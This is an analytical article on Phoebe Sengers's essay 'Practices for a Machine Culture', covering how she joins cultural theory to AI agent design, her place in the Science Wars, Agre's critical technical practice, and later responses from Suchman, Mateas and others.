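# Phoebe Sengers' "Practices for a Machine Culture": joining cultural theory to AI research

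## The essay and the disputes it entered

Phoebe Sengers's *Practices for a Machine Culture* (1999) is an essay about combining artificial intelligence (AI) research with cultural theory, the part of the humanities that studies how cultural forms, from novels to law, shape people's experience of themselves and one another. Sengers argues that humanist criticism of AI should change how researchers build AI systems, and she gives her own programs as an example. In the 1990s, scientists and humanists had argued in public, often bitterly, about who was entitled to describe science. AI researchers were also arguing among themselves about what an artificial agent should be, and the two disputes had begun to overlap.

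### Author and publication

Sengers trained in both fields. In August 1998 she submitted her dissertation, *Anti-Boxology*, to Carnegie Mellon University's Computer Science Department and its Program in Literary and Cultural Theory. Joseph Bates, an AI researcher, chaired her committee, which included Camilla Griggers, who advised on the theory, and Simon Penny, an artist who builds robots. The US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work, although Sengers reports on the dissertation's first page that military and corporate funding makes humanists suspicious of AI. By February 1999 she was at the ZKM, a centre for art and media in Karlsruhe. In *AI as cultural phenomenon* (1999), a post to the mailing list nettime, she looked back on eight years of interdisciplinary work and said that she wanted to be both a computer scientist and a cultural theorist.

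At Carnegie Mellon, Sengers did her technical work in Bates's Oz Project, a group that built characters for interactive stories. Her colleague Michael Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, explains that the group wanted its characters to be "believable", a term from the character arts for a figure who seems lifelike and whose actions make sense to an audience. Bugs Bunny is believable in this sense, though not realistic. The group judged a character by whether the audience found it believable, while most AI researchers counted the problems a program solved or measured how long a robot ran before it got into trouble. Sengers's engineering training, like her literary training, therefore included an interest in how people interpret machines.

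The essay belongs to volume 8 of *Surfaces*, a journal of the Université de Montréal's press, in an issue entitled "Humanities and Computing: Who's Driving?" The volume is dated 1999, and the issue's introduction, Jean Sébastien's *Présentation* (1999), dated 15 November, already summarises Sengers's contribution. Yet when Sebastien (2000), in *new on WWW*, announced the issue to an online discussion group on 28 January 2000, he listed her piece as still to come, under the title "Cultural Informatics: Artificial Intelligence and the Humanities". The published text is dated 15 December 2000 and cites several papers from that year. Much of it is older. The passages on agents and on the quarrel over science repeat the first chapter of her dissertation, often word for word, so Sengers had written them by the summer of 1998.

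The essay lists Sengers' affiliation as the German National Computer Science Research Center, where she worked in a media arts research group. She later joined Cornell University, where she holds posts in both Information Science and Science & Technology Studies, according to a UC Irvine profile page.

Sébastien had asked contributors whether computing was affecting the forms of knowledge specific to the humanities. Several of them wrote about scholarly publishing, web libraries and the editing of texts. Sengers applied the question to computing itself, and to the part of AI she had worked in.

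### Two kinds of artificial agent

That part was research on autonomous agents. In the 1990s, the term meant a program or robot that acted in a physical or virtual environment without step-by-step human control, and that its makers thought of as something like a creature. Sengers lists simulated animals, characters in interactive stories, robots that explore their surroundings, and programs that guided users around the Web. The Tamagotchi and the Microsoft Office paper clip brought the idea into ordinary homes. She traces the ambition back to W. Grey Walter's robot "turtles", which in the 1950s roamed in search of light and avoided obstacles. Researchers then spent many years on separate abilities such as vision, learning and speech recognition. They hoped to combine these into a complete agent one day, but often put off doing so indefinitely.

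There was no agreed definition of "agent". Strict definitions either excluded cats and insects or included toasters and thermometers. Sengers avoids the problem by treating the word as a metaphor. People call a program an agent when they find it useful, or attractive to funders, to think of it as an independent and fairly intelligent being. Her definition makes agenthood depend on the people who build, use and pay for the program, and much of her later argument builds on this idea.

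Researchers also disagreed about which features of living beings to copy. Sengers sorts them into two broad streams. In classical AI, the main stream, researchers treated intelligence as reasoning over internal symbols, pieces of data that stand for things in the world, and treated the body as secondary. Her examples include Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, which solved puzzles step by step, and Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which moved virtual blocks on a virtual table in response to simple English commands. Such programs did well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, but to their makers' surprise, the same methods did badly at tasks people find easy, such as seeing, moving about and carrying out a daily routine.

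Sengers describes several responses to these failures. Winograd gave up on AI. Most researchers kept the classical framework and widened it to cover the neglected problems. A "smaller but noisy group", whose movement Sengers calls alternative AI, decided that the framework itself was wrong. The movement's best-known figure was Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built mobile robots and set out his position in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). In a passage reproduced in How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, Brooks calls the symbol system hypothesis, on which classical AI rested, "fundamentally flawed". His robots used what he called a subsumption architecture, in which several loosely connected control systems competed to control parts of the robot's body, mostly in direct response to sensor input. The robot's overall behaviour resulted from this competition.

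Suppose an agent of each kind has to cross a room to a door, with a chair in the way. The classical agent follows a cycle that Mateas describes as sense, plan, act. It uses camera data to update an internal description of the room, with positions for the door, the chair and itself. It then searches possible sequences of moves for one that, in this description, reaches the door without touching the chair, and starts to move only once it has found one. If somebody shifts the chair while the agent is on its way, the description is out of date, and the agent has to stop, look again and make a new plan.

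The alternative agent runs a few simple behaviours side by side and keeps no description of the room. One behaviour drives it towards the light from the doorway, and another turns it away from anything close by. When the chair moves, the second behaviour responds to the new position as it would have responded to the old one. This agent copes well with change, but it may circle in a corner for a long time because it has no record of where it has been and cannot work out a detour.

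Both descriptions are extremes, and Sengers and Mateas each warn that few real systems fit either one completely. Mateas adds that neither camp had what the Oz Project needed. The group leaned towards the alternative side because a character must react quickly to its surroundings, but a character like Bugs Bunny resembles neither an insect nor a disembodied reasoner. Sengers therefore came to the dispute sympathetic to the alternative side but with reservations about both.

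### Science studies and the Science Wars

The other dispute concerned the cultural studies of science, or science studies, which examines how metaphors, institutions and social conditions shape scientific and technical work. In her dissertation, Sengers traces the field to literary studies. Scholars who had once studied only Shakespeare and his peers began to apply their methods to dime novels, then to film, and eventually to advertising, law, religion and science. She compares the result to literary criticism, in that a "science criticism" would try to improve scientific work by examining where its ideas come from and how they affect the rest of culture. Philosophers of science also examine scientific method, but science studies relates it to practices that many scientists and philosophers consider external to science.

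Some scientists saw cultural critiques of science as an attack. In *Higher Superstition* (1994), the biologist Paul Gross and the mathematician Norman Levitt accused what they called the academic left of misusing science for political ends. Two years later, the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article that the physicist Alan Sokal had filled with nonsense to see whether the editors would print it. The article appeared in a special issue on the "Science Wars", as the wider dispute became known.

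Sengers presents the Science Wars mainly as a failure of communication. Humanists complained that scientists passed off their own values as eternal truth, and scientists complained that humanists did not believe in reality. Both sides protested "incessantly — and correctly" that their opponents quoted them out of context. In a footnote to her dissertation, Sengers gives an example from her own experience. A cultural theorist, on being introduced to her, asked how it felt to be the instrument of global capital in replacing workers with machines. Sengers asked in return how it felt to train the next generation of happy consumers. She did not find the theorist's question unreasonable, but she thought its phrasing had shut off conversation from the start.

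Sengers also replies to Gross and Levitt, who by her account argue that cultural critics are irresponsible because they do not know the science they criticise. She answers that this argument works only if one leaves out people who do both science and cultural criticism, such as Richard Lewontin, a distinguished geneticist who also wrote influential books on the cultural side of biology. She counters the opposite charge, that scientists do not care what their work leads to, with the example of Martha Crouch, a botanist who came to think that the way her field was funded defeated its own ideals. These cases refute a blanket claim of ignorance, but they do not show how much of science studies came from people with Lewontin's knowledge, which was closer to the critics' real worry.

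Sengers discusses Sokal in less depth. She quotes his complaint about an academic subculture that "ignores (or disdains) reasoned criticism from the outside", and remarks that humanists could say the same of scientists. She does not discuss his hoax, which made the standards of cultural studies harder to defend.

### "On Babies and Bathwater"

The quarrel reached AI in the autumn of 1994, when *AI Magazine* published "On Babies and Bathwater" by Patrick Hayes, Kenneth Ford and Neil Agnew. Hayes and Ford were AI researchers, Agnew was a psychologist, and Hayes had been president of the association that published the magazine. The article is a fable in which two healthy infants, Representation Baby and Science Baby, are left with two new nannies. Situated Nanny stands for situated action, a branch of alternative AI whose members held that an agent's behaviour depends on its immediate surroundings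 far more than on plans. Radical Social Constructivist Nanny, or RadNanny, stands for sociologists who, in the authors' view, regard science as one myth among others. Full-page pictures show the babies in distress.

The fable's argument is mostly about representation. Hayes, Ford and Agnew agree with much of what Situated Nanny says, including that people often act without a plan. A driver going from San Francisco to the airport, for example, can get into the left lane of Highway 101 and stay there. But they reject the further claim that minds contain no representations, the internal stand-ins for the world that an agent uses in working out what to do. They attribute the critics' denial to what they call the "textual fallacy", the mistake of picturing a representation as a text or image that somebody consciously consults. They find this mistake even in the work of the anthropologist Lucy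 Suchman, whom they consider one of the subtler critics. They argue that she treated a plan inside a program and a plan on paper as rival views of one thing, when they are two different things.

They test the claim that knowledge is located in communities by imagining a plumber in a kitchen with a customer who knows nothing about plumbing. If the plumber leaves, no one in the kitchen can answer a question about pipes, so the knowledge must have left with the plumber. They allow that the *meaning* of what is in the plumber's head may depend on society, and say they are "quite sympathetic" to that idea. They deny only that the representations themselves are outside the head.

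The paper treats RadNanny more briefly and more harshly than Situated Nanny. It argues that sociologists who studied laboratories noticed that real scientists fall short of the ideal of disinterested inquiry, and concluded that all science is arbitrary. As evidence, it quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who wrote that the natural world has "a small or nonexistent role" in the construction of scientific knowledge. It then asks what the sociologists' own conclusions could rest on, if not on observation of the natural world, which includes scientists. Situated Nanny likes RadNanny's claim that knowledge belongs to the community because it seems to support her case against representations, but according to the paper, she probably doesn't understand what else that claim commits her to.

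In reply, Sengers observes that the heroes of the story are male babies at leisure and the villains are working women. She finds it most revealing that the authors align the two disputes, casting classical AI as good science and alternative AI as duped by science's enemies. She says they also misdescribe science studies, whose practitioners tend to be agnostic about the nature of reality and about whether science is arbitrary, and do not claim better access to reality than scientists have. She also objects that the tone, with its talk of a "cult", rules out productive discussion.

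Sengers' complaint about tone is fair, and her point about access to reality answers the question about special glasses by disclaiming them. Elsewhere her reply misses the argument. Hayes, Ford and Agnew criticized "parts of recent sociological thinking" and a position they called radical, but Sengers reads RadNanny as science studies in general and dismisses the word "radical" as little more than an insult. She replies that most of the field is more careful, which does not answer a charge against its most extreme members. She says that the quotations are out of context without restoring the context of any of them, and she does not address the case for representation, which fills most of their article. She also passes over the closing pages, where Hayes and his colleagues concede that a certain naive realism is wrong, credit even RadNanny with something of value, and call it healthy "to be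 obliged to examine our own assumptions from time to time". Sengers wants something close to this from AI researchers, though she wants the examination to change what they build.

### The question about practices

The essay opens with pagers, cell phones and the Palm Pilot. Sengers writes that people no longer merely receive goods from machines, as their ancestors did, but "live in and through them" at work, on errands and at home. She calls this a machine culture and asks which practices are adequate for intervening in its development. She uses "practice" to mean a trained way of working, with its own methods and habits of attention. Her question includes how a society should use its resources, which interventions in technology are possible, and which it would do better to avoid. She considers two existing candidates for the task, computer science and the cultural studies of science.

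## The argument that criticism should change technical work

### What each discipline lacks

Sengers writes that computer scientists know what machines people can build now and what they could build with more effort. They learn to spot a technology's shortcomings and propose remedies, but not to ask whether anyone should build a particular machine or how people will use it. She calls this a "disciplinary amnesia" in which computer scientists work inside the machine while the rest of society goes about its business outside.

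In a footnote she allows one exception, human-computer interaction (HCI), the branch of computing that studies how people use machines. She adds that HCI's existence gives other computer scientists a reason to concentrate on other things. In *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn*, a reply to two commentators on her technical work, Sengers (2004) concedes that her principles for designing agents become those of HCI if "agent" is replaced with "computational system". She was asking agent builders to adopt what HCI practitioners "have known all along". Part of the remedy therefore already existed within computer science, and might have spread from there without cultural theory.

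Cultural critics have the opposite strengths. They can trace how people take up a technology, how unnoticed metaphors favour some machines over others, and which political and economic arrangements make a technology possible. Their weakness, in a point Sengers credits to Richard Doyle, is that cultural studies has consumed practices but seldom produced them. Critics explain what is wrong with how engineers work, but rarely develop an alternative. They end up as a "disciplinary Cassandra", after the prophet whose warnings nobody believed. They also sometimes misunderstand technical work because they have not done it themselves.

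Sengers wants to combine the two disciplines because neither is enough alone. Humanists had already combined them by writing histories of computing, analysing texts with software, and borrowing chaos theory to interpret novels. But they studied or used computers without changing how engineers designed them. She therefore concludes that computing itself "must become a humanist discipline".

Sengers calls such a discipline cultural informatics, which means building technology on an understanding of computing as a cultural and historical phenomenon. The practitioner looks for the metaphors, prejudices and philosophical difficulties behind a technical approach, changes them, and builds something different. Sengers rules out using humanist results merely to optimise programs, and she has no interest in "analytic Shakespeare generators". One of her examples is the work of Warren Sack, a computational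 linguist who draws on cultural studies. Most programs for understanding stories try to extract an objective meaning from a text, and borrowing a theory of plot to make them more accurate would leave that goal unchanged. Sack questioned the goal and built a program that detects ideological bias in news stories from the roles the people in them play.

The argument does not fully support its conclusion. If two kinds of knowledge are each incomplete, it follows that somebody should combine them, but this could be done through joint projects, public regulation or better teaching. Knowing how technologies spread also does not settle how a society ought to spend its money, which was one of Sengers' opening questions. Near the end of the essay, she acknowledges that critically minded AI researchers had concentrated on meaning, philosophy and metaphor, and had neglected the political economy of computing.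 Political economy is the part of cultural criticism with the most to contribute on how resources are spent.

### Agents as theories of the self

A separate argument explains why AI in particular should interest cultural theorists, and why their work should interest AI researchers. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. "Agent", on Sengers's definition, is a metaphor drawn from living creatures.
2. Builders who use the metaphor draw on their ideas of what people and animals are like. The way they build agents therefore depends on those ideas and reveals them.
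3. Classical and alternative AI researchers build agents on conflicting assumptions. AI therefore contains rival theories of subjectivity, of what it is to be a person or self, as well as rival technologies.
4. Cultural theorists already study and debate these theories of subjectivity.
5. Cultural theory can therefore inform the design of agents, and agents can help theorists see what their theories imply.

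Sengers supports the argument with two pairings. The first matches classical AI with rational subjectivity, a view of the self descended from Descartes in which the mind is separate from the body and logical thought matters most. Her example is Allen Newell's Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents. A Soar program generates possible next steps, ranks them using stored rules, and takes one. When the rules do not settle the ranking, the program treats the tie as a smaller problem, works on that, and stores the result as a new rule. Sengers describes this as growing in knowledge "through inner rational argumentation". Most Soar models left out perception and emotion. She notes exceptions, citing a paper on control in a "highly reactive domain", the sort of setting that interested alternative AI researchers.

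Sengers matches alternative AI with schizophrenic subjectivity, a term that cultural theorists adapted from psychiatry but don't use to mean the illness. In this view, a person is a social, emotional and bodily being, immersed in a situation and driven by impulses that both cooperate and conflict. Her example is Brooks's subsumption architecture, in which control systems compete.

Alternative AI's agents resemble the schizophrenic subject of cultural theory in their inner conflict and dependence on their surroundings, but the resemblance is poor in social life. Sengers (2004) herself complains, in *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents*, that alternative AI researchers consider an agent's physical environment but not its social and cultural one. She quotes one of these researchers, Smithers, who wanted to use the word "agent" without the "associated baggage" of intention and purpose.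 A theorist of schizophrenic subjectivity would hardly recognise a self that lacked intention and purpose.

The claim that agents reveal what their builders think people are like also needs qualifying. Sengers grants that the creators of early classical programs often understood intelligence more subtly than their programs suggest, and that classicists never denied that humans have bodies. An engineer may leave the body out because it is hard to model. Her claim is safer when applied to a technical tradition, whose members absorb its assumptions largely without noticing, than to anyone's considered beliefs.

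Sengers later gave an example of such an assumption. Suppose a robot's camera triggers one walking style on carpet and another elsewhere. The program may contain no symbol for "carpet", so an alternative AI researcher may think it free of cultural presuppositions. But the designer had to divide the world into carpets and other surfaces to build it. The example shows that designers' categories enter even programs with no explicit symbols, though a category such as "carpet" falls far short of a theory of the self.

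Resemblance does not establish influence, either. Sengers explains the resemblance by saying that AI researchers live in the same culture as everyone else, so its ideas reach their work. This is surely true, but it is too general to explain why a particular researcher chose a particular design. She reports that AI researchers themselves attribute the split between the two camps to tensions in technical practice. Someone whose robot has to stop and make a new plan every time a chair moves has good reason to try fast reactions, regardless of what philosophers write about the self. To decide between these explanations, a historian would need to know what the researchers read, who taught them and who funded them. Sengers has evidence of this kind for David Chapman and Philip Agre, who designed agents together at MIT and drew on Suchman's anthropology, but for Brooks's architecture she offers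 only the resemblance.

Even proof that culture influenced a design would not show that the design has a technical fault. By Sengers' own account, both classical and alternative AI have cultural roots, so having such roots cannot be what makes a design fail. She needs to connect a particular assumption with a particular failure. She proposes, for example, that because science and engineering tend to discount subjective experience as unreliable, AI researchers leave it out of their methods, and their agents therefore come across as "shallow, stimulus-response automatons". This is plausible, but crude animation or a small repertoire of actions could leave an audience with the same impression. To test it, somebody would have to build an agent on a different assumption and see whether people responded to it differently.

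### Can the two frames of reference mix?

A more basic objection is that nobody can combine the two kinds of knowledge. Sengers takes it from the cognitive scientist László Mérő's *Észjárások* (1989), which she read in English as *Ways of Thinking*. Mérő starts from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's remark that some aspects of spirituality, morality and imagination may be impossible to model in a computer program, but that these would then stay inexplicable, because a scientific theory of the mind has to treat it as an automaton. Mérő accepts that science may therefore leave out many real and interesting things for ever, but he thinks this is unavoidable because "radically different reference systems cannot be mixed". A person's account of what grief is like and a measurement of how grieving people behave are judged by different standards, and on this view a scientist who substituted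 one for the other would no longer be doing science.

Sengers replies that researchers have already begun to mix the two frames of reference. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, for instance, had joined cognitive science to Buddhist meditation, arguing that a disciplined examination of experience can be subjective without being arbitrary. Sengers hopes for a "subjectivist" craft of building technology, whose practitioners would respect subjective experience and keep what they had inherited from science. Her reply depends largely on the word "craft", because Mérő's objection concerns scientific explanation, and someone can make a convincing character, as novelists and animators do, without a scientific theory of the mind. But the reply does not refute his claim about science. A program inspired by philosophy may also be quite ordinary once written, and then its author has used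 the two frames in turn without mixing them.

Suchman thought that something like this had happened in Sengers's own work. *Lucy Suchman responds (excerpt)* (Suchman, 2004), a comment on the essay about narrative and schizophrenia, describes a critical project and an account of an agent system side by side in "uneasy (dis)association". Suchman had been following the critique with growing interest when she found herself, like Alice through the looking-glass, in a world of system-building with its own problems and characters. Sengers partly agreed. She answered that joining such different worldviews is probably possible "only on a contingent basis, driven by particular problems and projects", and that it leaves readers without a single coherent viewpoint. This position is more modest than the one in the 1999 essay, because it drops any general synthesis and requires the combination to be justified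 separately for each project.

Sengers had a fallback for engineers who doubt the cultural theory altogether. They can treat it as "a kind of heuristic" and consider an agent's social and cultural context when its behaviour becomes incoherent. A heuristic can come from anywhere, so it no longer matters whether Brooks absorbed a postmodern idea of the self or whether Mérő's objection holds. But if the heuristic works, the engineer has a better program and no new reason to believe the theory, since some other source might have prompted the same change. Sengers herself says that the advice should sound familiar to technical researchers, because considering an agent's surroundings was already part of alternative AI. An engineer who used the heuristic and ignored the rest would also come close to the use of humanist results that she had ruled out in 1999.

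### Whether critics have to build

Sengers took from Agre the idea of a critical technical practice, in which technical workers examine their own assumptions and use what they find to change what they build. Yet Agre distrusted the demand that critics produce something, even though producing something is the obvious remedy if cultural critics have been consumers of practices. As a student at MIT's AI laboratory, he had come to think the field's basic ideas were mistaken. Colleagues told him that if he had a better alternative, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He believed in learning by building, but he thought this answer protected the ideas it was supposed to test.

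The word "planning" illustrates Agre's point. As a technical term it referred to a specific family of algorithms, but it was also used to describe almost anything purposeful that a person or program might do. A critic who built a program without those algorithms would be told that it was still planning and so was nothing new, while one who built no program would be told to come back with an alternative. Agre also argued that valuable criticisms go unpublished if every paper has to present a working system. He held that conceptual criticism was a contribution in its own right.

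Others have placed more emphasis on building AI systems. The computer scientist Alan Blackwell (2025), in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, takes from Agre the lesson that philosophers could contribute little to AI unless they were building it. Mateas (2004), in *Michael Mateas responds*, argues that criticism alone is not a critical technical practice, because the critic's tools are tools of negation and the practice must also produce new knowledge. Mateas's point is compatible with Agre's, because criticism without a program may fall outside the practice and still be worth having. Suchman's study of planning is the best evidence for this. She claimed no technical achievement, but by Sengers's account the study influenced AI researchers, some of whom built agents based on her ideas.

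Suchman's case also leaves open why one person should have both skills. Sengers argues partly that practising AI gives a critic knowledge that is hard to get except through experience. She also thinks that agent builders will not listen to critics who refuse to take part in their field. A critic could get some of this from a colleague. Terry Winograd and the economist Fernando Flores, whom Sengers includes in her history of the subject, together criticised the philosophy behind AI and then designed a system that tracked who in a workplace had agreed to do what.

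Suchman has since taken part in a collaboration of this kind. In 2023 David Gray Widder, who had just completed a doctorate in software engineering, obtained a large collection of US Defense Department calls for research proposals. He worked on it with Suchman and Sireesh Gururaja, a doctoral student in natural language processing who was himself funded by a Defense Department grant. Gururaja built a search tool to find the calls relevant to AI. The three concluded that even calls for "basic" research drew academics into a warfighting agenda. Each had learned enough to follow the others' questions without needing their full training. But their software served criticism, and they weren't trying to design a new kind of AI, so the project supports collaboration in general more than Sengers's particular argument for building AI.

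Blackwell asks whether one person can be both maker and critic in a field that changes as fast as AI, and suspects that this may be unrealistic. He sees collaboration as the alternative, with the danger that one discipline ends up merely serving the other. Widder had experienced a version of this as a doctoral student, when Microsoft Research hired him to find out why engineers were not using a booklet of guidance on responsible AI. He was expected to find problems on the level of the font being too small. When he asked the engineers whether their managers supported them in acting on the guidance, he was told that such questions introduced bias and that he needed more training in interviewing. Widder had a liberal arts background and was studying software engineering, so he already had experience of both sides, but he had no say over what the project was allowed to ask. Sengers, who was writing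 a dissertation for a committee that included a theorist and an artist, probably had much more say over her own questions.

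## How Sengers extended Agre's critical technical practice

### Impasses as clues

Agre had tried to be both maker and critic as a graduate student in the 1980s, and he spent much of the next decade working out what the attempt had taught him. In his book *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), he called for a critical technical practice that would make rigorous reflection "an integral part of day-to-day technical work". Two years earlier, in an article entitled "The Soul Gained and Lost", he had set out his reasoning in five postulates, which Sengers quotes in full. In paraphrase, they are:

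1. AI's ideas descend from philosophical ideas.
2. AI researchers try to work out the philosophical systems they have inherited.
3. They regularly get stuck, because those systems contain internal tensions.
4. They should welcome these impasses as clues to the tensions behind them.
5. Nobody can interpret the clues by technical means alone, but interpreting them can lead to new technical projects and a different understanding of technical research.

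In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, for example, Agre (1997) traces AI's picture of thought back to Descartes, whose theory of reason worked best for things that formal terms can describe completely, such as geometric shapes. Newell and Simon's early programs also dealt with such things, proving theorems and solving puzzles. In these tasks, a program's symbols contain everything about an object that could affect the result, so nobody has to ask how the symbols continue to match the object. But in a kitchen, an agent's symbols may be incomplete or stop matching the objects they represent. In a passage that Sengers quotes, Agre and Chapman point to "the growing complexity of plan executives", the programs that carry out plans, as a sign that trying to control the world is futile.

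To interpret this clue, Agre went outside AI. For about two years he kept detailed notes on episodes of his own housework, including recurring small troubles such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit during the washing-up. He also read the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who founded ethnomethodology, the study of how people organise ordinary activities. He concluded that AI should begin with routine activity in familiar surroundings rather than with problem-solving inside a head. His technical aim therefore became to build programs that improvise.

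The fourth postulate is the hardest to apply, because an impasse may also come from a bug or a slow processor. Agre allows that some difficulties are superficial, and he suggests a way to find the deeper ones. A critic who thinks a project misconceives human nature should first predict what would go wrong in practice as a result, then look for it. Done carefully, this would supply the link missing from Sengers's comparison of agents with theories of the self. But if the expected trouble doesn't appear, Agre advises asking how researchers might have overlooked it, perhaps through vague wording or the design of an experiment. He doesn't say when the critic should decide that the assumption was harmless.

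### Building on the opposite

Sengers draws a three-step procedure from Agre's book: find the metaphor that governs a technical field, think of its opposite, and build technology on the opposite. She calls this deconstruction, a term from literary theory. Mateas describes the method similarly and says the main opposition Agre inverted was between the mind inside and the world outside.

Sengers's example is the disembodied agent of classical AI. An engineer using this metaphor might give a program the coordinates of a cup and leave someone else to work out how the program would get them. The opposite metaphor is an embodied agent, which requires the engineer to ask what the agent can see from where it stands and how far it can reach. The program might record the cup as "the cup in front of me", a description that changes when the agent turns round. Agre used such descriptions, which he called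 deictic representation, in his own programs. The agent doesn't have to maintain a complete map, but the engineer has to find a way to handle objects that are out of sight. Sengers expects inverting any metaphor to bring a similar mixture of new possibilities and new constraints.

Sengers cites Brooks's robots as technology built on the opposite metaphor. But Brooks published his architecture in 1986, long before Agre's book, and Agre remarks that researchers such as Brooks had a less elaborate philosophical approach than his own. The robots are therefore an example of what an inverted metaphor can produce, but not evidence that anyone built them by following the three steps. The procedure also gives no rule for choosing the opposite. The opposite of planning could be improvisation, habit or obedience. These problems don't refute Sengers's claim for the method, because she says only that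 it widens the range of technologies people can imagine.

Agre's own programs show how much of an old metaphor can remain after an inversion. The first, RA, moved blocks in a simulated world. It reasoned through its situation afresh as quickly as it could, without making a complete plan in advance. Chapman wrote most of the second, Pengi, which played a video game by controlling a penguin and had a more realistic model of vision. Agre later recognised that both programs viewed their worlds from above, as if from infinitely far away, and acted only through a cartoon hand or the cartoon penguin. This overhead view, an ordinary convention for drawing diagrams, had brought back part of the detached reasoner he meant to replace. RA's blocks had their names written on them, so each symbol was already attached to its object. Pengi lacked this help and also had no body or firm place in the scene,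 so anything on the screen might matter at any moment, and it could keep track of an object only by following it across the screen.

Agre did not consider either program a failure, since both introduced techniques that might last. But he gave up his earlier belief that one could throw out AI's founding metaphor and start again. He came to see technical work as more like interpreting a difficult text, where each impasse leads to a better reading and another attempt. Sengers recognizes this and calls his method hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, but her three-step summary, read by itself, is closer to his earlier belief.

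Agre expected the practitioner to live with an identity split between design and critique. Besides personal resolve, this would require careers, social networks and ways of talking that could support work which both insiders and outsiders found strange. He had found it hardest to stay on constructive terms with researchers whose views he thought badly mistaken. By the time he wrote this, he had become a social scientist and doubted that he was still following this path himself.

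### A tradition in retrospect

Sengers gave the practice a history and a list of current members. She describes "a healthy if somewhat hidden tradition" of AI researchers who drew on the humanities, and takes a different method from each:

- Winograd and Flores used Heidegger to argue that people bring to any situation background assumptions that nobody can list completely, and so nobody can program completely. They then looked for situations in which a computer's literal-mindedness would help, which led to their system for tracking agreements.
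- Suchman noticed that AI's idea of planning depended on Western notions of planning a route, and asked what another society's notions would suggest.
- Chapman defended papers that "prove no theorems, report no experiments" but show a field a new way of thinking.
- Varela, Thompson and Rosch, who worked in cognitive science and philosophy, argued that students of the mind cannot claim to be objective if they ignore their own experience of having one.

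Sengers writes that Suchman arrived at the idea of situated action by "incorporating perspectives from Micronesian society". This is probably too simple, since elsewhere in the essay Sengers groups Suchman's work with Garfinkel's as ethnomethodology, which studies improvised, local action in any society.

The tradition is easier to see in retrospect than it was for the people in it. Agre names several of the same dissidents, including Suchman and Winograd, but says that they had never tried to form a school or movement. He and Winograd had published arguments that each other's technical ideas were less new than they sounded. Sengers traces the Heideggerian strand in Agre's work to Winograd, but Agre says that Suchman and the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus got him reading Heidegger and Garfinkel. Sengers explains the tradition's obscurity by saying that technical authors gain little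 by admitting that an idea came from feminism or Marxism. This is believable, but it makes influence hard to check, because her history is then consistent with authors either acknowledging a source or not mentioning it.

Her case is stronger for her own contemporaries, who described their work in these terms. Simon Penny, the artist on her dissertation committee, practised what he called "reflexive engineering", building robots that embody criticisms of robotics. Warren Sack followed his program for detecting bias with the Conversation Map, a tool that shows who talks to whom in large online discussions, and about what. Mateas worked with two artists on Terminal Time, which generates ideologically slanted historical documentaries based on an audience's responses. Sengers wrote that at a 1999 symposium on AI and narrative, critical technical practices "seemed to have moved into the mainstream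 of AI". She and Mateas had edited the symposium's papers, however, so she was judging the mainstream by a group sympathetic to her approach.

### What Sengers added

Sengers's first addition was subjective experience, which she wanted AI researchers to treat as a proper part of their subject. She took the idea from Varela, Thompson and Rosch. Agre had already used his own experience, and he believed that AI's concepts cut researchers off from an authentic sense of their own lives, but he studied housework mainly to find out how activity is organised. Sengers also asked why agents did not seem alive to the people watching them, which made the audience's experience part of the technical problem.

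Sengers also adopted two principles to decide what to keep from each discipline. The principle from AI is that building a program can reveal things that are difficult to reach by abstract thought. The one from cultural studies is respect for the richness of human and animal life, which no technical or intuitive way of knowing can exhaust. The two are in tension because finishing a program requires fixing categories and leaving things out, and the second principle implies that the result will always be incomplete. Following both means building a program and then distrusting it. But since every program omits something, the second principle is no help in deciding which omissions matter. For that she still needs something like Agre's search for impasses, or a complaint from a user.

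Sengers also extended the practice beyond AI. In HCI, she points to Kristina Höök, who developed ways of evaluating how pleasurable a system is to use instead of how efficient it is. Among artists, she praises Chris Dodge for *The Bed*, made for two people who are far apart. A pillow warms when the other person is present and vibrates with their heartbeat, while a curtain moves with their breath. Höök's work fits the practice well because it replaces one of her field's standards of success. The case for *The Bed* is weaker because Sengers explains why it feels intimate but doesn't say which technical assumption Dodge examined in making it. Unless a work has to examine such an assumption, any imaginative use of computers could be called critical.

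Sengers thinks the tradition neglects political economy because researchers can fairly easily smuggle the analysis of meanings and metaphors into the language of computing, but find it harder to do the same with questions of money and power. Agre's chapter includes some of this missing political economy. A foundation that supported military research paid for five years of his graduate education, and he suggests that the paper on Pengi became popular partly because American military planners had begun to want autonomous battlefield robots. He could not tell whether their thinking had also influenced his own. An account of how situated agents succeeded gives too much credit to their philosophy if it leaves out this history.

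### Which problem comes first

In her 2004 reply to Mateas, Sengers changed the definition of critical technical practice. As she read Agre, its practitioners meet a technical problem, understand it as a philosophical one, and return with a technical solution. Her own work on agents had followed this order, but Mateas began with what he wanted to communicate as an artist, and that decided which technical problems he took on. Sengers did not exclude his work from the practice for this reason. She argued that if technical and philosophical problems are two aspects of the same thing, the technical side need not, in principle, come first. She required only that the work proceed from both perspectives, together or by turns, and make sense as a single practice from each.

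This describes artists' work better, but it loses an advantage of starting from an impasse, which is knowing that something in the technology has gone wrong and being able to check whether a new design fixes it. Someone who starts from a philosophical objection may build a system that expresses the objection perfectly but has no bearing on any difficulty that engineers have. Such a system can still be worth building, but engineers would have less reason to take notice of it, and Agre had wanted philosophical criticism to become "evident as a technical matter".

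Mateas had also considered how many disciplines the practice needs. He took from Penny the image of an art practice with three legs: technical work, art and cultural theory. The first two produce new knowledge, and ideas pass between them through cultural theory. He found the same structure in Agre's work, which combined AI and the close study of everyday life with deconstruction. He also found it in Sengers's work, where the third leg was narrative psychology, the study of how people make sense of behaviour through stories.

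Sengers took Agre to mean that at least three disciplines are necessary, and answered that her own practice would then be "a very wobbly practice", because its psychological leg was much shorter than the others. She counted narrative psychology as part of her cultural theory. She argued that two practices are enough if one is technical and the other, such as art or cultural studies, includes a critical perspective and applies it to the technical work. Her position differs from Agre's mostly in how the disciplines are counted. She agreed that a critic with no other discipline would probably struggle to propose a concrete alternative.

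### From the builder's reflection to the user's

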